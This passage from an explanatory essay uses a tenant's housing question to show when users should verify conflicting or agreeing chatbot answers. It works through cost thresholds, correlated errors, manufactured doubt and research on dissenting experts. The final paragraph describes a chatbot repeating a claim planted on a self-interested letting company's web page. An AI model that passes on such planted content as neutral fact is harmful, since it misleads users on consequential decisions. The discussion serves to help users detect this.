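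There is less evidence that conflict leads people to check, and one related experiment suggests the opposite. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against each answer, with an uncertainty score for each argument, searched the web and opened links less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their answers, but not reliably more accurate. Seeing both sides may have felt like checking, so a tool that shows a conflict should also link to a source where the user can settle it.

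### When a ten-minute check is worthwhile

Suppose the tenant values her time at £15 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs her £2.50. As with the medical transcripts, a check that always finds the right answer is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss is more than the cost of the check. If moving out too early would cost her £1,000, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%, or 1 in 400. She should therefore check, because no chatbot has proved reliable enough on housing law to justify assuming a lower chance of error.

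The table shows how large the loss must be to justify the check in different situations. It uses the earlier example of two chatbots that are each 80% accurate on questions with two possible answers.

| What the user has seen | Chance of an error | Loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | More than £12.50 |
| Two answers that agree, independent errors | 6% | More than £42.50 |
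| Two answers that agree, correlated errors | 14% | More than £17.50 |
| Two answers that conflict | 50% | More than £5 |

If the chatbots' errors are independent, the second answer affects whether the tenant should check only when the loss is between £5 and £42.50. Below that range she shouldn't check even if the answers conflict, and above it she should check even if they agree. Correlated errors narrow the range to between £5 and £17.50. When the stakes are high, agreement between chatbots is not a good enough reason to skip the check, so the tenant should read the guidance either way. The conflict is useful mainly because it reminds her to do so.

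If a check finds only half of the errors, the loss from an error has to be twice as large to justify the check as it would if the check found them all. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out a similar policy for AI systems that can use either a weak check, which is unreliable but takes few resources, or a strong one that takes more. The best policy sets two thresholds for the weak check's result. The system accepts the answer above the upper threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and uses the strong check in between.

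Postponing the decision makes sense when waiting does little harm and the user can do something useful in the meantime. The tenant can look at other flats without giving up her own, and ring an adviser on Monday. If she waited without looking for more evidence, she would have less time to decide between the same two answers.

Sometimes it is better to postpone a decision without doing a quick check first. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (2026), which concerns AI agents that rely on stored information, shows that when a check is unreliable, its value can rise with the stakes and then collapse. Suppose two chatbots recommend different doses of a dangerous drug. If either dose would still be too risky to take after finding a reassuring web page, a quick search doesn't help the patient, and she should wait until she can speak to a pharmacist.

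### When the dissenting answer is the bad one

Conflicting answers can be a warning that one of them is wrong, but a poor or dishonest source can also contradict a correct answer. Someone who wants people to doubt a sound answer may only need to make the question look open, a tactic known as manufactured doubt.

Journalists face a similar problem when a small minority of experts dissent. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016) examines whether they can report the dissent without distorting the public's view of how much experts disagree. Displaying two chatbots' answers side by side carries the same risk, because it gives a careless answer as much space as a careful one.

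*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* tested how people react when someone disputes a scientist's claim. People believed the claim less when the dissenter was an expert in the field (average rating 6.37) than when the dissenter's expertise was unrelated (6.83). This is a sensible response, though the effect was small (d = 0.24). But a dissenter's conflict of interest made no significant difference overall, and belief was lower when the dissenter had both relevant expertise and a vested interest. People therefore did not seem to discount a dissenter who stood to gain, although Goldman lists signs of a vested interest among the evidence a novice can use.

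Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies to disagreement as well as agreement. If a website would have contradicted a chatbot's answer whether or not the answer was true, its objection gives the tenant no reason to doubt the answer. An objection from a second chatbot that is accurate and independent does give a reason, so a user who weighs the two objections equally gives the website far too much influence.

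The danger is greater when chatbots search the web, because one may repeat a planted claim in its own neutral style. Suppose a letting company publishes a page stating that two months' notice is enough for a sale, and one of the tenant's chatbots relies on it. To her, this looks like an ordinary disagreement between two AI systems. If she opens the link, she will find that the two-month answer comes from a company that has an interest in shorter notice. If both chatbots rely on the page, they will agree on two months and she will have no conflict to investigate.
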